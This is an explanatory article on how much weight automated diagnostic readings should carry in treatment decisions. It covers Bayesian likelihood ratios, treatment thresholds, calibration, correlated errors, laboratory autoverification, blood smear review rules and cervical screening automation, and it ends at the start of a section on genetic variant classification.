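# Limits on how far diagnostic AI can drive treatment decisions

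## How a diagnostic reading leads to a treatment decision

Diagnostic AI is software that derives a medical finding from something recorded or taken from a patient, such as a tissue slide, a scan, a heart tracing or a gene sequence. The finding, or automated reading, may be an outline on an image, a number between 0 and 1, or a label such as "malignant". A written report, a category, a guideline and several people usually come between the reading and a biopsy, an operation or a prescription, and the reading can gain or lose influence at each of these points.

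Three questions follow. The first is how much weight an automated reading gets, meaning how far it moves the estimated probability of disease (or the category on the report) once someone combines it with the other evidence. Many specialties use management-linked reporting schemes, which are fixed sets of categories that each carry a risk of disease and a recommended next step. The second question is whether these schemes limit how much a reading can contribute, however extreme its score, or just pass its weight along. The third is when a qualified person with the power to change or stop the output must examine the case before anyone acts on it. This review matters most before an invasive procedure (a biopsy, a catheter procedure, an ablation or an operation), because a clinic can repeat a scan but can't undo the removal of an organ.

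### One patient's path

Breast screening illustrates the whole path from a diagnostic reading to a treatment decision. A woman with no symptoms has a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Software processes the images and returns a score, often with a mark around a suspicious region. A radiologist examines the same images and decides whether to call her back. If she returns, she has further imaging, often ultrasound, and a radiologist assigns the result a category from the American College of Radiology's Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). The category carries a recommendation. If that is a biopsy, a doctor takes a tissue sample, usually through a needle, and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. Surgery is normally considered only after that.

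Two neighbouring categories matter most here because they tend to lead to different next steps. Category 3 ("probably benign") means a chance of malignancy of at most 2%, as Wang, Liu and colleagues explain in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025), and the usual response is a repeat scan after a short interval. Category 4A ("low suspicion") means a chance of more than 2% and up to 10%, and commonly leads to a biopsy.

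A screening programme can use the software's score to decide how many people read an examination, so the software can have influence before anyone has looked. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial that Wang and colleagues summarise, about 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist working with AI. The radiologist can then reduce the software's influence or add to it. She may dismiss a correct mark because she distrusts the software. If she trusts it too much, she may accept a wrong mark or even give up a correct judgement of her own, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

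A small change in a lesion's estimated risk, such as from 1.5% to 2.5%, can change the recommendation if it crosses the 2% line between categories. A reading can also cancel a biopsy by lowering the category. Wang and colleagues describe a model that combines an image-reading neural network with clinical and ultrasound features, which its developers tried on a cohort of 458 cases to downgrade 4A lesions. It moved 59.6% of them to low risk, and 1.5% of that group had cancer, which is under the 2% line. Anyone who later reads a report that gives only the category, such as 4A, cannot tell whether the software's score was middling or extreme.

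The biopsy provides a different kind of evidence. Once a pathologist has examined the tissue, the mammogram score has almost no bearing on whether to operate. That protection weakens if the pathology laboratory also uses software to read the slide, because this adds a new automated reading at the step closest to the operation. Some treatments are given without a tissue diagnosis and so lack this protection.

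The biopsy itself still has drawbacks. In one hospital's series of 2,433 biopsied cases, cited by Wang and colleagues, 44.5% fell in category 4A. About 8.8% of those were malignant, so roughly ten women in that category had a benign biopsy for each cancer found. After ten years of annual screening, 7–12% of women have had a biopsy that found no malignancy. Needle biopsies are generally safe, but open surgical biopsies lead to infection in 4–6% of cases and to a haematoma (a collection of blood in the tissue) in 2–10%.

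### What a positive reading is worth

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. But clinicians need to know how likely a patient who tests positive is to have the disease, as Habibzadeh (2025) points out in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*. This probability is the positive predictive value, and the negative predictive value is the probability that a patient who tests negative does not have the disease. Both predictive values depend on the prior probability, which is how likely the disease was before the test. A general practitioner and a cardiologist can both be right to interpret the same level of troponin, a blood marker of heart muscle damage, quite differently, because heart attacks are more common among the cardiologist's patients.

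The likelihood ratio separates what the test contributes from what the prior contributes. It is the number of times more often a result occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. For a positive result it equals sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), and for a negative one (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, give the rule for using it, which is Bayes' rule in odds form:

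odds after the test = likelihood ratio × odds before the test

The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. A test result multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, so the ratio measures exactly how much weight the result carries. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a cap on weight is a maximum ratio. Laboratories that classify genetic variants do the same arithmetic in points. Where software returns a score, each range of scores has its own ratio. A score of 0.99 may deserve far more weight than a score of 0.55 even if both count as positive, but confirming this requires data on how often such scores occur in sick and in healthy people.

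Sensitivity and specificity are only roughly fixed properties of a test, although textbooks treat them as fixed. Habibzadeh cites an umbrella review of 23 meta-analyses, covering 416 studies, in which specificity was lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity hardly changed. A likelihood ratio from a referral hospital may therefore not hold in a screening clinic. Clinicians also do not reliably multiply the pre-test odds by the likelihood ratio. Nixon and colleagues reanalyse a study that gave 553 practitioners four clinical scenarios and found widespread overestimation of the probability of disease, both before and after the test.

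Much software skips the likelihood ratio and outputs a probability directly. Calibration is how closely that probability matches the observed frequency of disease among patients with that score. Among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, for example, 10 in 100 should have the disease or later develop it (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, *Calibration*, 2019). Discrimination is a different property, the ability to give sick people higher scores than healthy ones. Developers usually report it as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which ranges from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect separation).

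ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, illustrates the difference. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 in a validation study of 894 women. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then score too low to be recommended advanced surgery.

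### The thresholds of Pauker and Kassirer

A probability does not settle what to do. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the probability of disease at which a doctor with no further tests available should be indifferent between treating and not treating. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, go through the derivation. There are four possible outcomes, each with a value: U1 for a sick patient who gets the treatment, U2 for a healthy one who gets it, U3 for a sick patient who goes without, and U4 for a healthy one who goes without. If p is the probability of disease, then

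expected value of treating = p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

expected value of not treating = p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Call B the net benefit of treating a sick person (U1 − U3), and H the net harm of treating a healthy one (U4 − U2). The two expected values are equal when p × B = (1 − p) × H, which gives

treatment threshold = H / (H + B)

Above that probability, treatment does more expected good than harm. Equivalently, treatment is justified when the odds of disease exceed H/B. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a positive reading are the prior odds times the reading's likelihood ratio, so the reading justifies treatment when that product exceeds H/B. How strong the reading must be therefore depends on the patient's prior odds of disease and on the proposed treatment.

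Thresholds vary widely between treatments. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable because it can kill quickly, with chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, where they want to be nearly certain. Van Calster and colleagues give 10% as a commonly recommended threshold for using ADNEX to choose between advanced and conservative ovarian surgery. This means accepting advanced surgery for up to nine women with benign tumours for each woman with a malignant one. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% (up to nineteen benign cases for each malignant one) to 40% (up to three for every two).

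Pauker and Kassirer added the possibility of a further test in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The single threshold then splits. Below a "testing" threshold the doctor should withhold treatment and not bother with the test. Above a "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing. Only between the two is the test worth doing, with treatment depending on the result. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, write the formulas out. With Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, they come to

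testing threshold = (1 − Sp) × H / [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B]

test-treatment threshold = Sp × H / [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B]

A positive test moves a patient exactly at the testing threshold up to the treatment threshold, and a negative test moves a patient exactly at the test-treatment threshold back down to it. Outside the range between the testing and test-treatment thresholds, no result can change the right decision. De Rooij and colleagues add an exception for expensive or harmful tests, which may not be worth doing for a patient who only just exceeds the testing threshold. A biopsy is such a test because, although the surgeon uses it to get information, it is an invasive procedure with its own H for the patient.

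### A worked example

Suppose hypothetical diagnostic software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The likelihood ratio of a positive reading is then 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

Among 10,000 people with a prior probability of 1%, as in screening, 100 have the disease and the software flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 who are healthy, so a flagged person has a 90 in 1,080 chance of disease, about 8%. If a patient's symptoms already put the probability at 30%, a flag raises her odds from 3:7 to 27:7, a probability of about 79%.

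A 2% threshold for biopsy implies an H:B of 1:49, meaning that the harm of a needless biopsy is 1/49 of the benefit of finding a real case. A 90% threshold for removing an organ implies an H:B of 9:1. After a positive reading, both patients are above the threshold for biopsy, but neither is above the threshold for organ removal.

The patient at 30% was already above the biopsy threshold before the software processed anything. For this biopsy, the testing threshold is about 0.2% and the test-treatment threshold is about 15.5%, so her probability was above both. A negative reading would have lowered it to about 4.5%, still high enough for a biopsy, so the reading should have made no difference to that decision. In this example, the decision depended on the reading only for the patient at 1%, who had less other reason for concern, because a negative reading would have lowered her probability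 to about 0.1%, too low for a biopsy.

For removing the organ, the band runs from 50% to about 98.8%. One positive reading can change that decision only if other evidence has already made the disease at least as likely as not. A patient at 30% would need a reading with a likelihood ratio of more than 21, and a patient at 1% would need one of more than 891. A rule that caps the reading's likelihood ratio at 9, however extreme the score, therefore in effect requires other evidence strong enough to bring the patient to 50%.

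If a second program, equally accurate and independent of the first, also returns a positive, the odds multiply by 9 again. The probability rises to about 45% for the screening patient and about 97% for the patient with symptoms, which is enough for the operation.

### When the second reading shares the errors of the first

That last step requires the tests to be conditionally independent, meaning that among people who have the disease, the result of one test gives no information about the result of the other, and the same holds among people who do not have it. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that if the tests meet this condition, enough repetitions give a reliable diagnosis even where one positive is negligible evidence. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call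 the condition a "strong assumption".

At the opposite extreme, if a program always gives the same answer when run twice on one image, the second positive has a likelihood ratio of 1. Most real pairs of readings probably fall in between. Two programs may have been trained on similar images. A radiologist may misread the same shadow that the software misread, especially if she has already seen the software's mark around it.

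Suppose the two readings in the example have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the sick and the healthy, as measured by the phi coefficient, one of the measures of dependence that Fanshawe and colleagues discuss. Each reading still has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. But the second program also flags 55% of the healthy people whom the first wrongly flagged, instead of 10%, and 95% of the sick people whom the first caught, instead of 90%. The second positive therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.7, instead of the 9 used when the readings were treated as independent.

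| Prior probability | After one positive | After a second, independent | After a second, correlation 0.5 | After a second, identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 45% | 14% | 8% |
| 30% | 79% | 97% | 87% | 79% |

The patient with symptoms reaches the 90% threshold only if the two programs' readings are independent. Measuring each program's accuracy separately cannot show whether they are. Estimating the correlation requires a study that runs both programs on the same patients.

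Shared errors also make a second reading less likely to catch cases that the first one missed. According to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, when two tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among people who tested negative on the first. In the example, the second program catches 45% of the cases that the first one missed, while an independent program would catch 90%. The same problem arises with a human reviewer whose mistakes resemble the software's. If the second test is given only after a positive first test, it cannot catch any of the cases that the first one missed.

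Analysts often don't account for dependence between tests. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* examined 22 British health technology assessments, the reports that inform decisions on what the health service should pay for. Sixteen considered combinations of tests. Most of those either did not discuss dependence or assumed independence, and two checked the assumption in a sensitivity analysis. The reports date from 2009 to 2015 and cover diagnostic tests generally, so they don't show how analysts currently evaluate AI, but using AI does not remove the problem.

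In breast screening, it is easy to count the same image evidence twice. The software's score influences the radiologist's category, which goes on the report. A later program or clinician may then combine the category and the score as if they were separate findings. The correct multiplier for the score reflects only what the score adds once the category is known, and it may be close to 1.

### What the thresholds leave out

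Patients differ in how they weigh H and B. Djulbegovic and colleagues therefore add a term to the formula for the relative value a patient places on the harms of treatment against the consequences of the disease. A patient who minds the harms twice as much has a threshold twice as high. Nixon and colleagues doubt that some of these harms can be quantified. They give the example of a woman considering the removal of both breasts because she has a BRCA1 mutation, which brings a high risk of breast cancer.

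One method starts from the probability of disease, p, and computes (1 − p)/p, which is how many times worse under-treating must be than over-treating for action to make sense. For the screening patient at 8%, the ratio is 11.5, so a biopsy makes sense if missing the disease would be at least 11.5 times as bad as a needless biopsy. Many patients could make that judgment without assigning a value to each outcome. A fixed category boundary sets the same ratio for every patient in advance.

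Even for an average patient, H and B can be very uncertain. The gap between calculated treatment thresholds and those physicians state is best documented for tuberculosis. De Rooij and colleagues report that calculations from the harms and benefits of treatment put the threshold at about 2–3%, while most physicians say they would not treat below 20–50%. One explanation is that doctors count a death from unjustified treatment as worse than a death from the untreated disease. When researchers in Rwanda added cost and regret to the calculation, the threshold rose from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% that the clinicians there gave by intuition.

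The threshold also depends on how ill the patient is. In a study that used written case descriptions of people with HIV and possible tuberculosis, it was 3.4% for an unstable inpatient and 79.6% for a stable one. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the threshold also changes as a patient improves or deteriorates. Software with one fixed cut-off has a particular ratio of H to B built into it, whether or not anyone chose that ratio deliberately.

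Some software predicts an event, such as a recurrent blood clot, instead of detecting an existing disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that if treatment is meant to prevent that event, the classic formula counts it twice, once in the probability and again in the benefit. They replace the formula with a threshold for the risk of the event itself, which is the risk of harm from the treatment divided by the proportion of events that the treatment prevents. A drug that seriously harms 2% of patients and prevents half of all events (illustrative figures again) is worth giving when the risk of the event is above 4%. Anyone who applies a cut-off for a detection model to a prediction model, or the reverse, will treat the wrong people.

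The arithmetic also assumes that the probability going into it is right, and a score that is right in one population can be badly wrong in another. With the numbers from the worked example, software developed in a clinic where 30% of patients had the disease could correctly print "79%" beside a positive reading. That figure incorporates the clinic's 30% prior. In a screening population with a prior of 1%, the same software would still print "79%" for the same image, but the correct probability would be 8%.

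Van Calster and colleagues describe a case where miscalibration would have changed treatment on a large scale. Researchers tested two scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease on 2 million British patients. The scores had nearly identical AUROCs, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. At the usual 20% threshold, QRISK2, which was well calibrated, would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention. NICE Framingham overestimated risk and would have selected 206. Choosing between the scores by AUROC alone would therefore have nearly doubled the number of men selected for intervention.

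Adjusting a model for how common the disease is does not always fix the problem. A model for obstructed coronary arteries was developed on patients from 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the condition. It overestimated risk in Innsbruck, even though 44% of patients there had the condition, which would normally lead to underestimation. Its predictions were also too extreme. Differences in how clinics measure things can cause such errors, as can overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data.

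Such failures may be normal away from the original site. *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* tested three models at 47 other hospitals. One was adequately calibrated at 3 hospitals, and the other two at 9 each. Predicting whether a child will return to hospital is a different task from reading a scan, so these figures do not transfer directly. Comparable figures for diagnostic software are often missing because calibration is the performance measure that medical machine-learning studies most often omit, according to the review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*.

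Wang and colleagues call for local calibration of breast-screening AI before use and periodic recalibration afterwards. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a precise calibration curve needs at least 200 people with the disease and 200 without. In a screening population where 1% have the disease, a hospital would have to follow about 20,000 people to find 200 who have it.

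## Which automated laboratory results are released without human review

Laboratories let software send blood results to patients' records without human review, a practice called autoverification, well before hospitals had neural networks to read scans. A program checks each result against rules set by the laboratory, then either files it or holds it for a person to review. Most of the rules simply compare numbers and involve no machine learning.

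The main guidance comes from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI). Its *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* (2006) covers the general design of rules for releasing results without human review. *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (2019), which CLSI reaffirmed without revision in June 2025, adds advice for chemistry, coagulation, blood counts and several other fields. The 2019 guideline excludes anatomic pathology, the examination of tissue and cells on slides, so it gives no guidance on releasing a program's reading of a biopsy without human review.

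### The checks on a single blood result

*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes the auto-verification rules at a university hospital in Çanakkale, Turkey. The program applies the rules simultaneously, and a potassium measurement is subject to all of them.

Some of the checks concern the equipment and the sample. Staff regularly run control samples, and automatic release stops if the analyser's readings of them break the quality rules. It also stops if the analyser raises a flag, for example because the sample has clotted. Another check is for burst red cells, which leak potassium into the tube and make the patient's level look too high. The result must also be within the range the analyser can measure accurately. If it is too high, the analyser or a technician dilutes the sample and measures it again.

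The delta check compares the result with the patient's previous one, if there is one from the past 90 days. The largest change that the program accepts is the reference change value:

reference change value = Z × √2 × √(CVa² + CVw²)

CVa is the variation of the measurement itself and CVw is the normal variation within one person, both as percentages. Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and √2 accounts for variation in both results. For potassium, the limit is 14.4%. A rise from 4.0 to 4.6 mmol/L is a 15% change, so the program holds the result even though many laboratories would consider both values normal. At 95% confidence, the check also holds about one in twenty results from patients whose condition has not changed.

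If a result is a critical value, meaning one so extreme that the patient may be in immediate danger, staff notify the clinician and a specialist verifies it by hand. The program also compares related tests. For example, a potassium above 7 mmol/L with a calcium below 8 mg/dL suggests contamination with EDTA, an additive in blood-count tubes that binds calcium and often contains potassium. Treating that patient for high potassium could be dangerous, because the real level may be normal.

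Finally, the result must fall within the autoverification limits, which for potassium are the ordinary reference interval. A result that breaks no rule goes straight to the record, and any other goes to a specialist with the name of the rule it broke. Once the program has held a result, any repeat measurement also goes to the specialist, whatever its value.

### How much software releases, and what gets through

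The program in Çanakkale released 71% of test results but only 21% of tubes. One tube usually supplies several tests, and a single held result holds up the whole tube. If each test had an independent 71% chance of passing, all the tests on a five-test tube would pass only 18% of the time.

Other laboratories report somewhat higher release rates for narrower groups of tests. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* reports a rate of 78.9% for 83,699 samples. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* compares 20 laboratories, among which the lowest rate was 43% even after the researchers improved the rules.

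A laboratory's limits largely determine how many results its software releases and whether it may release abnormal ones. In Çanakkale, the limits for most tests are the reference interval widened by the allowable measurement error, so most of the results the program releases are normal or close to it. It released only 23.5% of results for pro-BNP, a marker of heart failure. But Çinpolat notes that laboratories may instead use the 2nd and 98th percentiles of their own patients' results. In a hospital with many sick patients, a program using those limits would release many abnormal results.

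The same seems to happen with HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar used to diagnose diabetes and adjust its treatment. One version of the rules in *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* released 83.7% of results and held only 0.87% for falling outside the reporting limits, so many diabetic values were probably released. Releasing results without review is easier to defend for a chemical measurement than for a reading of an image, because the laboratory can test the analyser every day against samples of known concentration.

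There is much less evidence on missed errors than on release rates. In *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, two senior technologists rechecked 151 of 4,540 released results and found no error that the program should have caught. The true rate of missed errors could still be as high as about 2%, the upper 95% confidence limit when a sample of 151 contains no errors (roughly 3 divided by the sample size). The laboratory went on to release 43,224 specimens in three months, so a 2% rate would mean missed errors in more than 860 of them.

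Rechecking the numbers also can't reveal every error. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* reports that in about 1 sample in 1,000, the blood comes from someone other than the patient named on the label, and describes even that figure as an underestimate. If the patient has no earlier results and the other person is healthy, the rules above won't stop the sample. A specialist may not do better. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* describes an experiment in which Strylewicz and Doctor altered half of a set of glucose and HbA1c samples to imitate such mix-ups. Their program detected the altered samples with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the best laboratory expert.

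### When a blood count goes to a person

A blood count is harder to automate fully because some abnormalities show only in the shape of the cells. An analyser counts the red cells, white cells and platelets and sorts the white cells into types, a breakdown called the differential. If a result looks suspicious, a technologist examines a drop of the blood smeared on a slide. One American hospital group, MercyOne, sets out its criteria in *CBC Diagnostic Flowchart (Manual Differential/Path Review Criteria)* (2025). A normal differential goes into the patient's chart. Findings that prompt a smear review include any blasts, which are immature cells that can be a sign of leukaemia.

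The best-known rules for when a technologist should review a blood smear date from 2005. *The international consensus group for hematology review* (Barnes, McFadden and colleagues, 2005) describes how experts drew up 83 rules, tested them on 13,298 samples in 15 laboratories and reduced them to 41. The International Society for Laboratory Hematology lists the final set in its *Consensus Guidelines*. Under these rules, a technologist should look at the slide if, for example, the white cell count is below 4 or above 30 billion per litre for the first time, or if the analyser newly flags possible blasts.

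The words "first time" let software file some abnormal blood counts too. Many of the rules do not require another review if a person has already confirmed the abnormality and the count has not changed much since. Under these rules, the delta check can also exempt a result from review, whereas in Çanakkale it can only stop a result from being released.

In the 2005 test, staff examined a smear from every sample, including those the rules would have cleared, so it is possible to count what the rules missed.

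| | Positive smear | Negative smear |
|---|---|---|
| Rules called for review | 1,483 | 2,476 |
| Rules did not call for review | 386 | 8,953 |

The ISLH figures of 18.6% false positives and 2.9% false negatives are shares of all samples. The rules missed 386 of the 1,869 samples with a positive smear, or 21%, so their sensitivity was about 79%. Their specificity was about 78%. Some of the missed findings were probably minor, since moderate changes in red cell shape counted as positive. The published totals do not separate minor findings from missed blasts.

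Vaughan, Alli and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of International Consensus Group for Haematology smear review rules*, tested the rules on falciparum malaria, which needs prompt treatment. The rules triggered a review of 132 of the 153 Johannesburg samples that contained the parasite, including those from every patient with severe malaria. Most of the 21 missed samples had fairly normal haemoglobin and platelets. Software following these rules would have released the blood counts for those 21 samples without review, and the diagnosis would have depended on a doctor suspecting malaria and ordering a test for it.

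The analyser's own flags can also miss serious findings. Romano, Romeo and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Evaluation of the Sysmex XN-9100 WDF–WPC Workflow*, studied a flag for blasts and abnormal lymphocytes at a hospital in Florence. A haematologist found such cells in 1,114 of 4,531 reviewed samples, and the flag was absent in 131 of the 1,114. Of those 131 samples, 109 contained blasts, about a fifth of all the reviewed samples with blasts. The laboratory found them only because another rule had sent the samples for review. The hospital ran 75,882 counts during the five-month study, which has no smear results for the samples that weren't reviewed. The haematologist could also see the flags, which may have influenced the readings.

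Flagged samples in Florence went through a second automated test. Romano and colleagues suggest that a negative result on this test could help laboratories review fewer smears when other criteria agree. The second test was negative for 370 samples, but 72 of them contained blasts or abnormal lymphocytes. If a laboratory skipped the smear for all 370, the two tests together would miss 203 of the 1,114 abnormal samples, or 18%.

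Sending every result to a person would be wasteful. Brown, Simonds and Mosse (2026), in *Improving laboratory criteria to reduce unnecessary peripheral blood smear reviews by pathologists*, studied a later step, in which a technologist passes a smear to a pathologist. Of 1,782 such reviews at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 89% added nothing to the technologist's reading. Abnormal platelet counts alone triggered 310 reviews, none of which changed anything. When technologists asked for help because they could not classify a cell, the pathologist changed or added to the reading 77% of the time. A technologist's doubt was therefore a far better reason for review than an abnormal platelet count alone, but when software files a result automatically, no technologist sees it first.

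Vanderbilt dropped three of its numerical triggers, and monthly reviews fell by 17%. Brown and colleagues could not count the abnormalities that never reached a pathologist. They also cite an international working group's May 2026 recommendations to tighten or drop several of the 2005 cut-offs for white cells and platelets.

Some laboratories now review smears on a screen. A digital analyser photographs the cells and sorts them into provisional types, and a technologist confirms or corrects the sorting. *Evaluation of MC-80 automatic blood cell morphology analyzer* calls these two stages preclassification and verification.

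*Red and white blood cell morphology characterization and hands-on time analysis* shows why the second stage is necessary. The study compared the DI-60, a widely used analyser, with manual review on 291 smears. For schistocytes, which are fragments of red cells, the analyser had a sensitivity of 97.2% but a specificity of 10.4%. A positive finding had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so it barely raised the odds that schistocytes were present. Schistocytes can be a sign of a clotting disorder that needs urgent plasma exchange, so an unconfirmed report could lead to unnecessary invasive treatment. The analyser detected spherocytes, elliptocytes and teardrop cells in less than a third of the samples that had them. A technologist can reject a false schistocyte on the screen fairly easily, but will find it harder to notice a cell type that the software has not flagged.

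### Cervical slides and the "no further review" setting

Cervical screening has the longest record of automated image reading. In a Pap test, a clinician collects cells from the cervix and a laboratory examines them for changes that could turn into cancer. The main abnormal categories on the report are atypical cells of uncertain significance (ASC-US), low-grade lesions (LSIL), atypical cells that might be high-grade (ASC-H), high-grade lesions (HSIL) and cancer.

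Under US regulations implementing the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, a cytotechnologist, who is trained to screen slides but is not a doctor, may issue the final report on a normal cervical slide alone, but a pathologist must confirm any slide that the cytotechnologist reads as showing reactive changes or abnormal cells.

The regulations also try to limit missed abnormalities. The laboratory must rescreen at least 10% of the cases read as negative, including some from women at higher risk, before it reports them. Nobody may screen more than 100 slides in 24 hours. If a woman turns out to have a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory must re-examine her negative slides from the previous five years.

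AutoPap, later sold as FocalPoint, automated part of the cytotechnologist's job. It scanned each slide and scored how likely the slide was to be abnormal. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed laboratories to file the lowest-scoring slides, up to 25% of the total, as needing "no further review", without anyone looking at them. People examined the remaining slides, and the machine selected some of these for a second human check.

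The main British test of automation was MAVARIC, a randomised trial that Kitchener and colleagues published in 2011. It covered 73,266 samples from women aged 25 to 64, mostly in Greater Manchester. A third of the samples had a manual reading only. The rest had both a manual and an automation-assisted reading, so the researchers could compare the methods on the same samples. In the assisted reading, FocalPoint or its competitor, the ThinPrep Imaging System, selected areas of the slide for a person to examine. The target condition was CIN2+, meaning cancer or a precancerous change of at least moderate grade.

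Automation-assisted reading was 8% less sensitive than manual reading, a loss of about 6 percentage points if manual reading finds 79% of cases. Its specificity was 0.6% higher, which did not make up for the lost sensitivity. Kitchener and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend it for primary screening.

According to the full trial report, the "no further review" setting would have missed less than 1% of CIN2+ cases if laboratories had used it only for routine screening samples. Most of the lost sensitivity probably came instead from slides that a person examined at locations the software selected.

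### Genius

Enbom and Liu (2026), in *Cytopathology in focus*, describe FocalPoint and the ThinPrep imager as forerunners of Hologic's Genius Digital Diagnostics System. The FDA authorised Genius in January 2024. Innolitics reproduces the agency's decision summary in *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI algorithm*.

A scanner makes a digital image of the slide, which holds between 5,000 and 100,000 cells. A neural network picks out cells and clusters and displays them in a gallery of five rows, each with six main images and six more available. A cytotechnologist or pathologist must look through the whole gallery and can also move around the full image of the slide. They then assign the category. If they are still uncertain, they examine the glass slide under a microscope.

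The software can influence the diagnosis even though it assigns no category and its output officially carries no diagnostic weight. It selects about 30 images from thousands of cells and groups them into rows by diagnostic category, which suggests an answer to the reader. The glass slide is a safeguard only if the reader has doubts, and the reader may have none if the network leaves the only abnormal cluster out of the gallery.

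Hologic's clinical study compared Genius with manual reading on 1,994 slides from four sites. The likelihood ratios in the table follow from the sensitivities and specificities that Innolitics lists.

| Finding, or anything worse | Sensitivity: Genius / manual | Specificity: Genius / manual | Likelihood ratio of a positive: Genius / manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASC-US | 91.7% / 90.1% | 91.0% / 92.2% | 10 / 12 |
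| LSIL | 89.1% / 84.7% | 91.7% / 94.1% | 11 / 14 |
| ASC-H | 87.8% / 79.6% | 94.2% / 97.0% | 15 / 27 |
| HSIL | 81.5% / 74.0% | 94.8% / 97.2% | 16 / 26 |

Readers using Genius found more high-grade lesions but also raised more false alarms. An HSIL reading made with Genius multiplies the odds of a high-grade lesion by about 16, compared with about 26 for one made by hand. The report uses the same label for both, and a doctor who treats them as equivalent will give the Genius reading too much weight. A normal reading is slightly more reliable when made with Genius than when made by hand.

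Sensitivity for cancer was 66.7% with either method. A cancer reported as a high-grade lesion also counts as a miss at that threshold, so this figure doesn't mean that a third of the cancers looked normal.

The Genius results look better than MAVARIC's, and the software is much newer. But MAVARIC tested automation in the routine work of a screening programme, which is a harder test than a manufacturer's study of about 2,000 slides.

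### Filing normal results and the harm of a missed cancer

Most of these systems let software file normal results and send abnormal ones to a person. The exceptions are blood tests with wide limits, repeat blood counts with known abnormalities, and Genius, where a person also reads the normal slides. Levy and Vaickus, in *Automated assessment of cytology specimens*, likewise say that cytologists should review automated assessments to confirm the findings.

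The usual arrangement in effect limits only what a positive reading can do without human review. A high AutoPap score could not by itself send a woman for a biopsy, but a low enough score could clear her slide without human review. This protects patients from needless procedures but leaves them exposed to missed disease. A person sees each false alarm within days and can correct it, but a missed lesion goes unnoticed until the woman has another test or becomes ill, which may be years later.

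Having a person look at every slide would not catch every lesion, because people miss them too. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* is an audit of the Polish screening programme in which experts re-read 374 false-negative slides from women who later had invasive cervical cancer. They judged 54.6% abnormal, 12.6% unsatisfactory for evaluation and only 24.3% normal. To disguise these slides, the auditors mixed in 830 that screening had passed as normal. The experts called 23.9% of those abnormal, so they may have been too ready to see abnormalities. Even so, the difference between the two groups is large enough to suggest that the original readers overlooked many real lesions.

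MAVARIC's figures allow a rough estimate of how many cases human review of the filed slides would find. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 women screened have CIN2+ (an illustrative figure). At 79% sensitivity, manual reading misses 210 of them, and assisted reading misses about 63 more. If software files the 25,000 slides with the lowest scores and these contain 1% of the cases, it misses at most 10. A cytotechnologist reviewing those slides with the usual sensitivity would find about 8 of the 10, or one for every 3,200 slides. At five minutes a slide, each case found would take more than 260 hours. The cytotechnologist would probably find more disease by spending that time on the other 75,000 slides, which contain nearly all the missed cases.

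This argument depends on the score being as reliable in everyday use as it was in the trial, which a laboratory can only confirm by having people read a sample of the filed slides. It also depends on cervical precancer developing slowly. A woman whose slide the software wrongly files will usually be tested again within a few years, often while the lesion is still treatable. Missing falciparum malaria because a blood count looks normal is more dangerous, since the patient may have only days to get treatment.

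## How genetic variant classification limits the weight of computer predictions

Genetics laboratories set a numerical limit on how much a computer prediction may contribute to a diagnosis. Sequencing a patient's genes often reveals variants (differences from the usual sequence) whose effects nobody has studied. Many are missense variants, which swap one amino acid in a protein for another. Some of these swaps disable the protein, but many do nothing. Software can score all missense variants in advance, but a wrong answer can do lasting harm. For example, a healthy woman told she has a disease-causing variant in the gene BRCA1 may choose to have her breasts and ovaries removed.

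### Five classes and a points total

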